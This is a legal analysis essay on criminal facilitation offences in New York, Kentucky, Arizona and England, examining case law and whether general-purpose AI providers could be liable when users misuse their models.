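# Criminal facilitation laws and the liability of general-purpose AI providers

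## Why facilitation exists as an offence separate from complicity

Criminal facilitation is an offence in New York and a few other American jurisdictions. In New York's version, a person commits it by giving someone else the means or opportunity for a crime while believing that person probably intends to commit one. The helper need not want the crime to happen. Complicity is an older and more serious form of liability, under which someone who deliberately helps with a robbery is guilty of robbery. The lawyers who drafted facilitation had in mind gun dealers, car owners and telephone companies, who supplied something useful and had no particular interest in what others did with it. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, nearly all of them lawful) are in a somewhat similar position.

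### Helpers, states of mind and unfinished crimes

Accomplice liability, or complicity, is a way of convicting one person of a crime that another person carried out, not a separate crime. A getaway driver, for example, is guilty of the bank robbery and can receive a robber's sentence. Almost any help is enough, even if it is minor and the crime might well have happened without it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018) reviewed American case law and found accomplices who had supplied guns or money, kept lookout, or sent the victim to the attacker. The doctrine does not cover every shopkeeper and landlord whose business helps a criminal, because liability also depends on the helper's state of mind.

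The mental element of a crime is the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. American codes commonly rank four: purpose (which New York calls intent), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a landlord sets fire to a house and a lodger dies in it. The landlord acted with purpose if they meant to kill the lodger, and with knowledge if they wanted the insurance money but were practically certain that the lodger would die. They were reckless if they realised that somebody might well be inside and set the fire anyway, and negligent if they never thought to check when any reasonable person would have.

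An inchoate offence, such as attempt or conspiracy, is complete whether or not the harm follows. Two people who agree to rob a bank and buy masks for the robbery have committed conspiracy even if they abandon the plan the next morning. Facilitation in New York is not inchoate in this sense, because the help must in fact have aided a felony, although liability also depends heavily on what the helper believed when giving it.

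Most American courts require that an accomplice act with the purpose of bringing about the crime, though judges have long disagreed about this. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission gave the example of a car salesman who persuades a customer to buy a vehicle, knowing that the customer will use it to rob a bank. Under the commission's draft, the salesman is an accomplice only if he also wants the robbery to happen. A getaway driver would be guilty of bank robbery, but a salesman without that purpose would be guilty of no crime unless a separate offence covered him, even though he also knowingly provided a car for the robbery.

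### New York's intermediate offence

New York made criminal facilitation a separate offence in the Penal Law it enacted in 1965. Richard Denzer, executive director of the state commission that drafted the code, explained why in a June 1968 discussion printed in *Drafting a New Penal Law for New York* (Schwartz, Denzer and Skolnick, 1969). He described a dealer who, in the course of a legitimate business, sells a gun to a customer who has convinced the dealer that he will use it for a murder. Under the old law, prosecutors could either treat the dealer as an accessory, which required an intent he did not have, or let him go. Denzer wanted an "intermediate liability" for the dealer, and Article 115 of the new law created it.

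Denzer and a colleague from his staff, Peter McQuillan, also wrote a commentary on the new code, and judges have relied on it ever since. In *People v. Volante* (1973), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, quoted the commentary's description of a helper who acts "indifferently but knowingly", such as someone who lends a friend a car knowing that the friend means to commit a robbery. Denzer and McQuillan thought such a person culpable "to a marked degree", but clearly less so than the robber. Volante had handed his car keys to a man who was going to fetch heroin for an undercover officer posing as a buyer. The judge ruled that prosecutors could charge Volante with facilitation but not with selling the drug.

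The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, included more of the commentary's examples in *People v. Gordon* (1973). One is a night watchman who looks the other way when a burglar friend arrives at the warehouse. Another is a telephone company that provides service to a person, knowing that this person intends to use it for bookmaking. The telephone company is the more relevant example for AI because a telephone line is a general-purpose service sold to the public, and two of the people closest to the drafting thought the company could be guilty of a crime for supplying it. Their example concerns only one subscriber, though, and it assumes the company knows the subscriber's plan, while the statute requires only "believing it probable."

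It is harder to say how far indifference differs from purpose in practice, because nobody can observe either one directly. The New York appellate judges who decided *People v. Letizia* (1986) split over this question. Carmela Letizia knew that her husband and two friends were planning a robbery to get somebody's cocaine. She cut up her stockings to make masks for them and gave her husband gloves. During the attempted robbery the next evening, someone shot and killed a young woman. The majority let the facilitation charge go ahead but dismissed the charges that treated Letizia as an accomplice, including felony murder, because they saw no proof that she shared the robbers' intent or had any stake in the outcome. Justice Boomer dissented, arguing that a jury could infer from her knowledge and willing help that she wanted the robbery to succeed, and that an accomplice did not need to profit.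 If more judges reasoned as he did, the gap that Denzer described would be much narrower, and prosecutors would have less use for a lesser offence to fill it.

### A doctor's prescriptions

The New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Lipton* (1981) concerned a professional supplier. Norman Lipton, a general practitioner in Cazenovia, New York, wrote over 100 false prescriptions for Demerol, quaaludes and stimulants during eight months in 1978. The people he named on them were rarely his patients, and one was dead. Stephen Raia brought him most of the names. Raia, his friend Charles Sallin and others took the prescriptions to local pharmacies. They used some of the drugs themselves, and Sallin sold others on the street. Lipton received half the money. After Sallin died of a Demerol overdose in August, Raia went to the police and agreed to carry a transmitter to his next meetings with Lipton.

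A jury convicted Lipton, a doctor, of many offences, including six counts of criminal facilitation and three of criminal sale of a controlled substance, one of which brought a sentence of six years to life. The Court of Appeals reversed all three sale convictions. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not "sell" it under New York's Penal Law, so Lipton could be guilty only as an accomplice to someone else's sale. The court accepted that writing a prescription knowing it would serve an illicit purpose was intentional help, but it also required a "specific interest" in having the drugs sold to a third party. A doctor who was indifferent to whether the person collecting the pills resold them had no such interest, and so could not be an accomplice to the sale.

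The principle affected the result less than it might seem. On two of the occasions, the police had seized the prescriptions before anyone could use them, so there was no sale for Lipton to be an accomplice to, and another prescription was for drugs he took himself. Only the last conviction really raised the question of indifference. A go-between had asked Lipton for a prescription for a man named Gory, who obtained the quaaludes and gave them to his friends, and the prosecution had no evidence that Lipton knew of this or had any interest in it. Lipton was also not quite as detached a supplier as the court's reasoning implied, since he took half the proceeds and the same judges upheld his conviction for conspiring to sell drugs. But they also left the facilitation convictions in place, and they listed facilitation, along with solicitation and conspiracy, among the charges that could still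 be brought against a doctor who knows that his prescriptions supply the illegal trade.

In *People v. Kaplan* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a man's conviction as an accomplice to a drug sale. At his cousin's request, Kaplan had taken cocaine from a filing cabinet, given it to an undercover detective and begun counting her $15,000. The prosecution did not have to prove that he specifically intended to sell the drug, because the crime required only knowledge. The court read the phrase "specific interest" in *Lipton* as a passing remark about intentional help, which Kaplan had plainly given. It distinguished him from a facilitator, who need only help while "believing it probable" that he is doing so.

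The offence is still used against people who play a peripheral part in a crime. In *People v Watson* (2012), a New York Court of Appeals case, the defendant had taken an undercover officer by bus to meet a dealer and handed over the officer's $40. The trial judge acquitted him of selling cocaine, because he might have been acting only for the buyer, but convicted him of misdemeanour facilitation. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, citing a provision that lacking the mental element of the main crime is not in itself a defence to facilitation. Watson, Letizia, Volante and Lipton all dealt in person with somebody they helped, which the telephone company described in the commentary would not have done.

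### What an AI provider supplies

An AI provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model or offers access to one, can supply several things. Most familiarly, a user types a request and the provider's computers send back text, code or an image. Users can also ask for actions. An agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, may look something up, write a program, run it and send off the result, so that software on the provider's machines carries out steps the user would otherwise have had to take. A provider can also sell access through a programming interface, which lets other businesses send requests from their own products. The provider may then know the business but not the person typing, who is the business's customer. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can download such an open-weight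 model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

Publishing weights resembles the gun dealer's sale because the supplier hands something over once and has no part in what follows. A chat service is closer to the telephone line, except that it generates the content it delivers, while the telephone company only carried what callers said.

An accomplice charge against any of these suppliers would require proof of purpose, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) shows how hard that would be. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It was a civil suit, but federal law barred it unless the manufacturers had themselves broken the law, so the outcome depended on the criminal law of complicity. Justice Kagan, writing for all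 nine justices, applied Judge Learned Hand's 1938 formula that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". An ordinary merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. The justices had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but they called this indifference. They had taken the same view in 2023 of social media companies whose billion-plus users included supporters of the terrorist group ISIS.

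An AI provider would describe itself in much the same way. It offers its model to anyone on standard terms, which usually forbid criminal use, and earns only the ordinary fee from a user who commits fraud. A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot does more than a gun or a social network, because it fits its help to the request. One reason the justices gave for ruling for the social media companies was that nobody had accused them of advising ISIS, and a step-by-step answer to a user's question looks a lot like advice. But the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the company wanted the crime to succeed. A tailored answer is poor evidence of that, because the software produces it without any employee reading the question. The case would be stronger if staff had singled out a criminal customer and encouraged the business. In 1943 the justices upheld the conviction of a mail-order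 pharmacy that had promoted sales of enormous quantities of morphine to one doctor, with discounts, after federal officials had warned it about such buyers.

The justices have since reasoned similarly in a civil copyright suit. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, they held unanimously in March 2026 that an internet provider was not liable for its subscribers' infringement, because it had neither induced the infringement nor tailored its service to infringement. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, saw potential implications for generative AI services. The decision does not bind criminal courts on facilitation, but it suggests that the justices are reluctant to treat knowledge as intent.

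Denzer's commission designed facilitation for people who are indifferent to the crime they aid. Indifference protected the gun manufacturers, but under a statute like New York's a prosecutor would not have to show that the provider wanted the crime to happen. A lower mental element would not cure the other weakness in Mexico's case, which was that Mexico could say only that the manufacturers had knowingly helped some dealers, not which ones. New York's statute, too, refers to aid to "a person who intends to commit a crime". Florida's investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made it a practical question whether a company that serves millions of people through one model can believe that any particular one of them probably intends a crime, and how a prosecutor could prove that it did.

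## What the statutes say, and whether the crime must actually happen

A lawmaker adapting criminal facilitation to AI would probably want an offence with three features: it covers anyone who provides the means or opportunity for a crime, it requires only a belief that the crime was probable, and it applies whether or not the crime happens. New York's statute has only the first two. Kentucky and Arizona have similar offences, and two British laws also deal with people who help others commit crimes, but none of these has all three features. The legislatures that relaxed one requirement were stricter about another.

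### The texts

New York's basic offence is section 115.00 of its Penal Law (New York State Senate, *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*). A more serious version applies when the helper believes that the other person probably intends to commit a class A felony, the most serious category, which includes murder (New York State Senate, *Criminal facilitation in the second degree*). Two further degrees raise the penalty for adults who help a child under sixteen commit a felony.

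Kentucky's *Criminal facilitation* and Arizona's *Facilitation; classification* use New York's phrase "means or opportunity" but require knowledge of the other person's plans. England has no general offence called facilitation, but Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* creates three offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which also apply in Northern Ireland. A narrower British law, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (*Computer misuse offences*), covers supplying programs and other articles for hacking.

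| Law | Act | Mental element | Completion requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 115.00 (fourth degree) | Conduct that provides a person with means or opportunity for a crime | Believing it probable that one is aiding a person who intends a crime | Yes. The conduct must in fact aid a felony (or any crime, if an adult helps a child under 16) | Class A misdemeanour |
| New York 115.05 (second degree) | The same, for a class A felony | Believing it probable that one is aiding a person who intends a class A felony | Yes. The conduct must in fact aid that felony | Class C felony |
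| Kentucky 506.080 | Conduct that provides a person with means or opportunity for a crime | Knowledge that the person is committing or intends to commit a crime | Yes. The conduct must in fact aid the crime | From class B misdemeanour to class D felony, depending on the crime |
| Arizona 13-1004 | Providing a person with means or opportunity for an offence | Knowledge that the person is committing or intends to commit an offence | None in the current text | From class 3 misdemeanour to class 5 felony, depending on the offence |
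| England, section 44 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence | Intent to encourage or assist it | No | Same maximum as the anticipated offence; life for murder |
| England, section 45 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence | Belief that the offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it | No | Same as section 44 |
| England, section 46 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting one or more of several offences | Belief that one or more of them will be committed, without a belief as to which | No | Up to the longest maximum among those offences; life if one is murder |
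| UK, section 3A(2) | Supplying or offering to supply an article, including a program or data | Believing that it is likely to be used in a computer misuse offence | None in the text | Up to two years in prison |

Kentucky's law has only the first of the three features, since it requires both knowledge and a completed crime. Arizona's has the first and probably the third. Section 45 of the English Act, the closest of that Act's three offences to facilitation, has the third feature and a broad version of the first, because it covers any act capable of assisting. It lacks the second because the helper must believe that the offence will happen. Section 3A(2) comes closest to having all three. It requires only a belief that the article is likely to be used in an offence, and it does not require a completed crime, but it covers only articles and only computer crime.

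The penalties also differ a good deal. Someone in New York who helps with an armed robbery that takes place may face only the misdemeanour, which carries at most 364 days in jail. In England, someone who helps believing that a robbery will happen can be sentenced as severely as a robber, even if the robbery never happens.

### New York requires a completed felony

In New York, the helper's conduct must be conduct "which in fact aids such person to commit a felony", so somebody must commit a felony and the help must contribute to it. A provider would not be guilty if a user obtained bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and did nothing with them, or if the user ignored the chatbot and followed a manual. Unlike some laws on aiding crime, New York's does not require the help to be substantial. The offender does not have to succeed either, because attempting a serious crime is often itself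 a felony. The facilitation charge against Carmela Letizia, who made masks for her husband and his friends, went ahead although they only attempted the robbery.

A trial judge in Queens applied this requirement to a business in *People v. Mejia Real Estate Inc* (1998). In May 1997, two undercover police officers went to the company's office and asked to rent a house. On the way to see one, an officer told the agent that it would be a brothel. The agent replied that this house would not suit, because the police had recently closed a brothel there and the press had covered it extensively. He said he would look for a better one. Two weeks later, a second agent, Winston Mackay, took the officers to a secluded house in Whitestone and discussed with them how to make it more private and fit in more bedrooms. The owner then told them that somebody else had already rented it, and the police arrested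 Mackay.

A grand jury indicted both Mackay and the company for attempting to promote prostitution and for criminal facilitation. Justice Sheri Roman found enough evidence that Mackay was the company's agent for it to stand trial with him. But she dismissed the facilitation count because nobody had committed the crime they had allegedly aided. She relied on *People v. Gordon*, in which the state's highest court had described the person helped as someone who intends a crime and "subsequently does commit it in a felonious form". She added that the only crime committed was a misdemeanour. She let the other count go ahead, reduced to a misdemeanour attempt, because New York's prostitution law separately covers people who provide premises.

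Roman's ruling does not bind other courts, but the statute's wording and *Gordon* support it. If other courts follow it, stings will be a poor way to build a facilitation case against an AI provider. Investigators can pose as criminals and record what a chatbot tells them, but they will not commit the felony the statute requires. In *People v Watson*, by contrast, the undercover officer posed as a buyer, so there was a real dealer whose sale Watson could facilitate.

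It is unclear whether a prosecutor could avoid this problem by charging attempted facilitation, and Roman did not discuss it. New York's general attempt law applies to a person who intends to commit a crime and acts on that intention, but a facilitator need not intend the felony that completes the facilitation. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody can attempt an offence that depends on a result they are indifferent to. The prosecutor would answer that the helper intended to give the help, which is all the offence requires the helper to do. A court would have good reason to hesitate before accepting that reading, because it would make nearly every act of help that led to no felony an attempt and leave the words "in fact aids" with little practical effect.

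A helper can be convicted of facilitation even if the person who committed the felony is not. Under section 115.10 (New York State Senate, *Criminal facilitation; no defense*), it is no defense that the offender was never charged, was acquitted, or was legally incapable of committing the felony, for instance because of insanity. The prosecutor must still prove at the helper's trial that the felony took place. In a case against an AI provider, it would not matter that the user had died or fled abroad. If the user testified against the provider, section 115.15 would require other evidence connecting the provider with the facilitation, which the provider's own records of the conversation might supply.

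Kentucky has much the same rule. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Criminal facilitation; no defense*, it is no defense that the offender escaped prosecution or was convicted of a different crime. But under the statutes' *Criminal facilitation; exemptions*, a helper who makes "a substantial effort to prevent" the crime before it happens is not guilty. That could matter to an AI provider whose staff discover a user's plan after the model has already helped with it. Promptly calling the police would probably qualify. Closing the account is less certain to qualify, since the user could still act on what they had learned or switch to another service.

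### Arizona removed the words

Arizona once required actual aid too. The Arizona Supreme Court's *State v. Gooch* (1984) quotes the section, which then required that the help "in fact aids such person to commit the offense". Those words are missing from both the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Facilitation; classification* (2010) and the current text. Read literally, the current text makes a person guilty as soon as they knowingly provide the means or opportunity to someone they know intends to commit an offence.

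An Arizona jury might nevertheless hear the old rule. The *Revised Arizona Jury Instructions* (2022), the State Bar of Arizona's model directions for judges to read to jurors, still state that facilitation requires proof that the defendant's conduct "in fact aided the other person". The State Bar cites the 1980 statutory language and a 1997 case that quoted the old wording. This looks more like a failure to update the instruction than a considered view of the new text, and model instructions cannot override a statute in any case.

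Arizona's code and a federal appeals court both treat facilitation as a preparatory offence, which suggests that the crime facilitated need not happen, but the court did not decide that question. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Facilitation; classification* (2026) is in a chapter called "Preparatory Offenses". In *Sara Sanchez-Resendez v. Loretta E. Lynch*, a 2015 immigration case, the Ninth Circuit called Arizona facilitation "an inchoate offense". The court was deciding whether a woman's conviction for facilitating the transport of marijuana involved moral turpitude, and its decision did not depend on whether the transport had happened.

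Calling facilitation a "preparatory" or "inchoate" offence is weak evidence that the statute covers crimes that never happen. *State v. Tellez* (1990) called it a preparatory offence when Arizona's statute still required actual aid. Kentucky's section requires a completed crime, although it appears in a chapter titled *Inchoate offenses* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2025). A defendant in Arizona could also rely on the ordinary meaning of "facilitate". In interpreting a federal law against using telephones and similar devices to facilitate drug crimes, the Ninth Circuit (2004) reasoned that nobody can "facilitate" an offence that is never committed.

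The legislature's removal of the words is stronger evidence than any of this. Arizona probably does not require the crime to be completed, but none of these decisions holds that, and the first provider to face such a charge would have a respectable argument that completion is required.

The knowledge requirement might give such a provider more protection. In *In re Christopher R* (1997), a boy had invited friends to a party at an empty house that his grandmother had leased shortly before her death. Thirty or forty young people came, broke windows and damaged the walls. The state charged him with facilitating criminal damage and argued that he must have known what would happen if he invited that many teenagers to a vacant house. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed because, although a reasonable person might have suspected it, the state had to prove that he was aware or believed that his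 guests would do damage when he let them in, and it had no evidence of that. The state's better argument was that he had known about the damage while it was going on and done nothing, but the record did not rule out that he had tried desperately to stop them.

Like the boy with the house, an AI provider that opens its service to the public can expect trouble from somebody without knowing of any particular person who plans it. Arizona's definition of knowledge includes belief, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the provider was certain or had proof. But the provider must still believe that the other person intends an offence, whereas in New York it is enough to believe that this is probable.

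Arizona also lets prosecutors choose freely between facilitation and heavier charges. David Gooch lent a loaded gun to a man named Wussler after learning that Wussler wanted to shoot someone, and drove him to a place near the victim's apartment. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider facilitation as an alternative to murder, and the jury convicted Gooch of negligent homicide, for which he received six years. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision, holding that facilitation is not a lesser form of murder that a defendant can ask the jury to consider, because a person can commit murder without facilitating anything. The justices acknowledged that a Kentucky court had decided the opposite in 1977, under that state's wider definition of a lesser offence.

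A separate facilitation offence does not ensure that a prosecutor will use it, rather than complicity, against a minor participant. In the Arizona Court of Appeals case *State of Arizona v. Antonio Junior Marrufo* (2010), Marrufo had led an undercover officer to a man who sold the officer forty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. Watson had done much the same in New York and was convicted of facilitation as a misdemeanour. Marrufo, who had two earlier felony convictions, asked for a facilitation instruction, did not get one, and went to prison for seven and a half years for attempting to sell a narcotic.

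### English law drops completion but asks for a firmer belief

Under section 49(1) of the English Act, a person can be guilty whether or not anyone commits the offence they encouraged or assisted. Mrs Justice Farbey explained the background in the High Court of Justice's *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022). Under the old common law, encouraging a crime that never took place was an offence called incitement, but giving practical help towards one, such as lending a friend a crowbar for a burglary, was not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, called this a "major defect" in 2006, and Parliament removed the distinction the following year.

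Omar Scott exchanged dozens of calls and texts with David Sika, a prisoner in Bristol who kept an illegal mobile phone in his cell. A district judge sentenced Scott to four months in prison under section 45 for encouraging Sika to keep the phone. The judge thought that Sika would have had no reason to take the risk if nobody had answered his calls, and that it did not matter whether he would have kept the phone without Scott. Scott's lawyers argued in the High Court that the section could not apply to a crime already under way. Farbey rejected this because the Act covers help with continuing a crime as well as starting one. So if a company believed that a user was running a fraud and would continue, each further useful reply from its model could be an act "capable of" assisting.

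It would be harder to prove that the company had the necessary belief. Section 45 requires a belief that the offence will be committed, not just that it is probable. Two other provisions relax this requirement. Under section 49(7), it is enough to believe that the offence will happen if certain conditions are met, as when a burglar plans to break in if the owners are away. A prosecutor might argue that the company believed a user would commit a crime if the user turned out to be a criminal, but the same could be said of practically every customer, and this reading would make the word "will" meaningless.

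Under section 47, a helper can also be liable if they were reckless about the other person's state of mind. Suppose a provider believes that a customer will send a certain email to thousands of pensioners asking for money. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the provider was sure the customer was dishonest. It would be enough on this point that the provider realised the customer might be dishonest and unreasonably carried on. This makes section 45 broader than its heading suggests, particularly for services that can see what a user is going to do but not why.

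Section 50 gives defendants a defence of acting reasonably, which New York's Article 115 does not. Defendants are not guilty if they prove that their actions were reasonable in the circumstances they knew about, or in the circumstances they reasonably believed to exist. Courts must consider how serious the anticipated offence was, the defendant's claimed purpose, and any authority the defendant claims to have acted under.

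An AI provider would argue that it is reasonable to keep a useful service open to the public even though some people misuse it. That is a good argument about the service as a whole, but it is much weaker for a user the provider has already singled out, because refusing one person doesn't affect the others. It is weaker still if the anticipated crime is a mass killing. The provider would also bear the burden of proof and might have to disclose a good deal about its safeguards to meet it.

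The Act can apply to American companies, because under section 52 defendants can be guilty wherever they were, provided they knew or believed that the offence might take place at least partly in England or Wales. Section 49(4) gives some protection to a provider that sells access to other businesses, since a person cannot commit the section 45 offence by assisting someone else's offence of assisting. Section 45 therefore does not apply if the provider believes only that a business customer will give criminals help that they may or may not use, but it might apply if the provider believes that the criminals will commit the crime and that its own service will help them.

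Lawyers have complained about this part of the Act since Parliament passed it. Farbey quoted the commentators David Ormerod and Rudi Fortson, who called the drafting "tortuously difficult". The Justice Select Committee reviewed the provisions in 2013, and its chair, Sir Alan Beith, said in *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* that the government had described "trenchant criticism" as "interest". The courts have been more tolerant. The LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to hold section 46 too vague, and Farbey said that judges must give effect to provisions even when they are complex.

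### The nearest match is a law on hacking tools

The *Police and Justice Act 2006* added section 3A, which contains three offences, to the Computer Misuse Act. The second is the most important for suppliers. It covers anyone who supplies or offers to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer misuse offence, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer or impairing its operation. Because an offer is enough, the crime can be complete before the buyer receives the article, let alone uses it. A sting like the one in Queens could therefore lead to a conviction under this section.

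An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form. A provider whose model writes malicious code for a user plainly delivers data, as does a developer who publishes a model's weights. A company that only lets people use a model on its own computers less obviously supplies an article.

Section 3A(2) also differs from New York's law in that the supplier's belief must concern the article's likely use rather than a person's intention. A developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no idea who will download it, yet be confident that somebody will use it to break into a computer. The section does not specify whether "likely to be used" means likely for each copy or likely for at least one copy among thousands. On the second reading, the developer of almost any capable coding model would be at risk.

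European lawmakers chose a narrower rule. The official notes *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* quote an EU directive that requires member states to punish the supply of hacking programs only when the supplier intends a crime and the program was designed or adapted primarily for that purpose. A rule limited to such programs would not cover a general-purpose model. Section 3A(2) does not require that the supplier intend a crime or that the program be made primarily for one.

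### Whether to punish help that leads to no harm

The simplest argument for not requiring the crime to happen is that a helper's guilt should not depend on events outside the helper's control. The Law Commission's complaint about the old English law points to this argument. A supplier who sells poison to a man he believes will kill his wife has behaved just as badly whether or not the police stop the husband on the way home. Criminal law already accepts this reasoning for attempt and conspiracy.

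Another reason not to require a completed crime is prevention, which matters more when the possible harm is very large. If a user seems to be planning to release a pathogen, a law that applies only after the release does little for the victims. The threat of prosecution might still deter a provider in advance under New York's rule, but more weakly, because most help with terrible plans never leads to a completed crime and the provider could expect to avoid liability. Without a completion requirement, a prosecutor would also not have to trace a particular crime to a particular conversation and show that the model's answer contributed.

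The objections have a lot to do with evidence. A completed crime is usually the best proof that the person who received help intended one. Without it, the jury has to infer from a conversation what the user was planning, and then what the provider believed about it. The user might have been a novelist, a security researcher or a teenager trying to be shocking. Jurors could easily convict a provider for believing in a criminal intention that never existed. The English Act allows this, because the offence depends on the provider's belief rather than the user's actual intention.

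A person who has helped under Kentucky's law can still avoid guilt by trying to prevent the crime. Under section 45, however, the offence is complete once the person has acted with the necessary belief, so a later warning to the police cannot undo it, though it might persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. Section 45 therefore gives a company less reason to look for and report its mistakes.

Requiring that the crime actually happen also limits how many conversations could lead to charges against a provider with millions of users. Without that requirement, every reply to a user whom the company believed was probably a criminal could be an offence, even if no crime followed. Companies would then refuse more requests from people with lawful reasons for asking. They might also choose to learn less about their users, so that nobody at the company would form the belief that prosecutors must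 prove.

These objections are strongest against a law that doesn't require the crime to happen and also accepts a belief that it is merely probable, because there may then be neither a crime nor a confident belief in one to confirm that anything was seriously wrong. They are weaker if the law covers only a few grave crimes or requires a firm belief about a particular person. For hacking tools, Parliament accepted a belief that a crime was likely and didn't require the crime to happen, but it set a maximum sentence of two years. For crime in general, where the helper can receive the same sentence as the offender, it required a belief that the offence will be committed and added a defence for people who act reasonably.

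## What counts as providing means or opportunity

New York's statute requires more than a belief that someone plans to commit a crime. The helper must also have done something that gave that person the means or opportunity for the crime and that in fact aided a felony. Article 115 does not define "means or opportunity," so the meaning comes from a handful of decisions, most of them about street drug sales. In several of them, the judges found that apparent help was not enough.

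### Directions to a dealer

In May 1969, Charles Gordon met an undercover state trooper at a restaurant in Batavia, New York, and learned that he wanted to buy marijuana. Gordon told the trooper about a major dealer, suggested that he try there, and gave him directions to the address. The trooper went and bought $20 worth from a man named Newlon. A jury convicted Gordon of facilitating Newlon's sale, but in *People v. Gordon* the New York Court of Appeals reversed the conviction and dismissed the indictment.

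The person who receives the help must already intend the crime when the help is given. Chief Judge Fuld considered whether Gordon could have aided Cryan or Newlon. Gordon may well have thought that Cryan intended a crime, but possessing the marijuana was only a misdemeanour, and the statute requires a felony. Newlon did commit a felony, but he had never heard of Cryan when Gordon gave the directions. He therefore could not yet have intended to sell to Cryan, and Gordon could not have believed that he did.

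This reasoning protects an AI provider less than it protected Gordon. He spoke to one man and a different man committed the felony, but when a chatbot user asks how to defraud pensioners and then does it, the person who received the answer also committed the crime. The rule about timing helps a provider more, because a user who asks out of curiosity and decides to commit a crime a month later did not intend it when the model answered.

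Gordon had also argued that talking is not "conduct", so nobody could commit facilitation by words alone. Fuld left that question for another case, but the commentary by Denzer and McQuillan suggests that the drafters would have disagreed with Gordon. Fuld repeated its examples of the gun seller, the telephone company and the night watchman. Judge Breitel, who wrote separately, mentioned another of its examples, from a time when most abortions were illegal in New York. A doctor advises a patient against an abortion but, when she insists, gives her only the name of an abortionist. If that is facilitation, a chatbot's text can be too, unless the constitutional protection of speech prevents it.

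Breitel, joined by Judge Jasen, agreed that Gordon should go free, but thought it did not matter whether Newlon knew about the buyer. He reasoned instead that the statute "does not contemplate a casual act" that happens to help bring about a crime, and that merely directing someone to a source of drugs is not enough. He did not explain how the doctor's referral differed, though it may have been more deliberate.

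The four judges in the majority did not adopt Breitel's limit, so it is not binding, though a provider would surely cite it. A chatbot's answer is casual in the sense that nobody at the company considers it individually. But the company built the service to produce such answers, and an exchange in which the model works through one obstacle after another goes well beyond a recommendation.

The New York Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *People v Watson*, where a man took an undercover officer by bus to a dealer. The court reasoned that Watson gave the dealer an opportunity to sell by bringing him a customer, and that he was "integral" to the transaction. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, pointed out that a buyer also gives the dealer an opportunity, yet nobody can prosecute a buyer for facilitating the sale. His objection shows how much the word "opportunity" could cover if judges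 read it literally. It would not cover encouragement, however, so a chatbot that only tells a user to go ahead has supplied neither means nor opportunity. The English offences might still apply, because they extend to encouraging a crime.

### Help that makes no difference

In *People v. Llanos* (New York Court of Appeals, 1991), a woman on the landing of a Manhattan apartment building saw police officers climbing the stairs with a search warrant. She shouted "Police, Police" and knocked on the door of the apartment they were heading for. The officers arrested her, entered through the unlocked door and found cocaine, 256 vials of crack and a gun. A trial judge convicted her of facilitating the occupants' possession of drugs.

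The Court of Appeals agreed with a lower appeals court that the conviction could not stand. The prosecution had no evidence that her warning let the occupants keep the drugs any longer than they would have "had defendant done nothing". She had therefore provided neither means nor opportunity, and had not in fact aided anyone. The lower court had also held that the crime must come after the help, which would exclude aid to somebody already committing the crime. The Court of Appeals did not endorse that rule, so New York law remains unsettled on whether a provider could facilitate a fraud that began before the user opened the chat.

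The help must also be connected to a felony that was actually committed. In *Matter of Luis O* (2006), decided by New York's Appellate Division, First Department, a heroin dealer told his young cousin to follow a prospective customer to a cash machine and make sure that he did not call the police. The boy did so, then walked a few feet behind the dealer while the dealer sold heroin to someone else, an undercover officer. Guarding the first customer may have been useful to the dealer, but there was no evidence that this customer ever bought anything. Walking behind the dealer did not help the sale to the officer, and the court dismissed the case.

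Profiting from a crime is not facilitation either. Kevin Lampkin told an undercover officer that he was looking for drugs too, went with him to a seller, and then took one of the officer's two packets of heroin as a tip. Justice Riviezzo of the New York Supreme Court, Bronx County, dismissed the indictment in *People v Lampkin* (2007) because there was no evidence that Lampkin had led the way, pointed out the seller, praised the drugs or handled the money. By the same reasoning, a fraudster's monthly subscription payment is no evidence that the AI provider aided the fraud.

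Riviezzo contrasted this with *People v. Collins*, a 2005 Brooklyn case. In that case, a man pointed to someone nearby and said "Go with him" after an undercover officer asked him who was selling crack. The Brooklyn judge found enough evidence for a charge on the theory that the man had aided the buyer. Riviezzo did not decide whether that theory was sound. If it is, a gesture and a few words can amount to facilitation, provided they lead directly to the crime.

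Under these decisions, much of what a chatbot might tell a criminal does not count as providing means or opportunity. An answer does not aid the crime if it only repeats what the user already knew or concerns a different plan. A prosecutor needs evidence that the user used something from the conversation to commit the crime.

### Substantial assistance

Other American jurisdictions require a certain amount of help. The Tennessee Code's *Criminal responsibility for facilitation of felony* (2026) applies to a person who knows that somebody intends a specific felony and "knowingly furnishes substantial assistance". In *State of Tennessee v. Shannon Jones* (2010), the Court of Criminal Appeals of Tennessee accepted very little help as substantial. Jones was in the driver's seat of a car when a woman working for the police came to his window. He said he only took cocaine from his passenger and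 handed it to her. The judges treated this as practically conceding substantial assistance, although the passenger could presumably have leaned across and handed it over himself. The trial court sentenced Jones as a career offender to twelve years.
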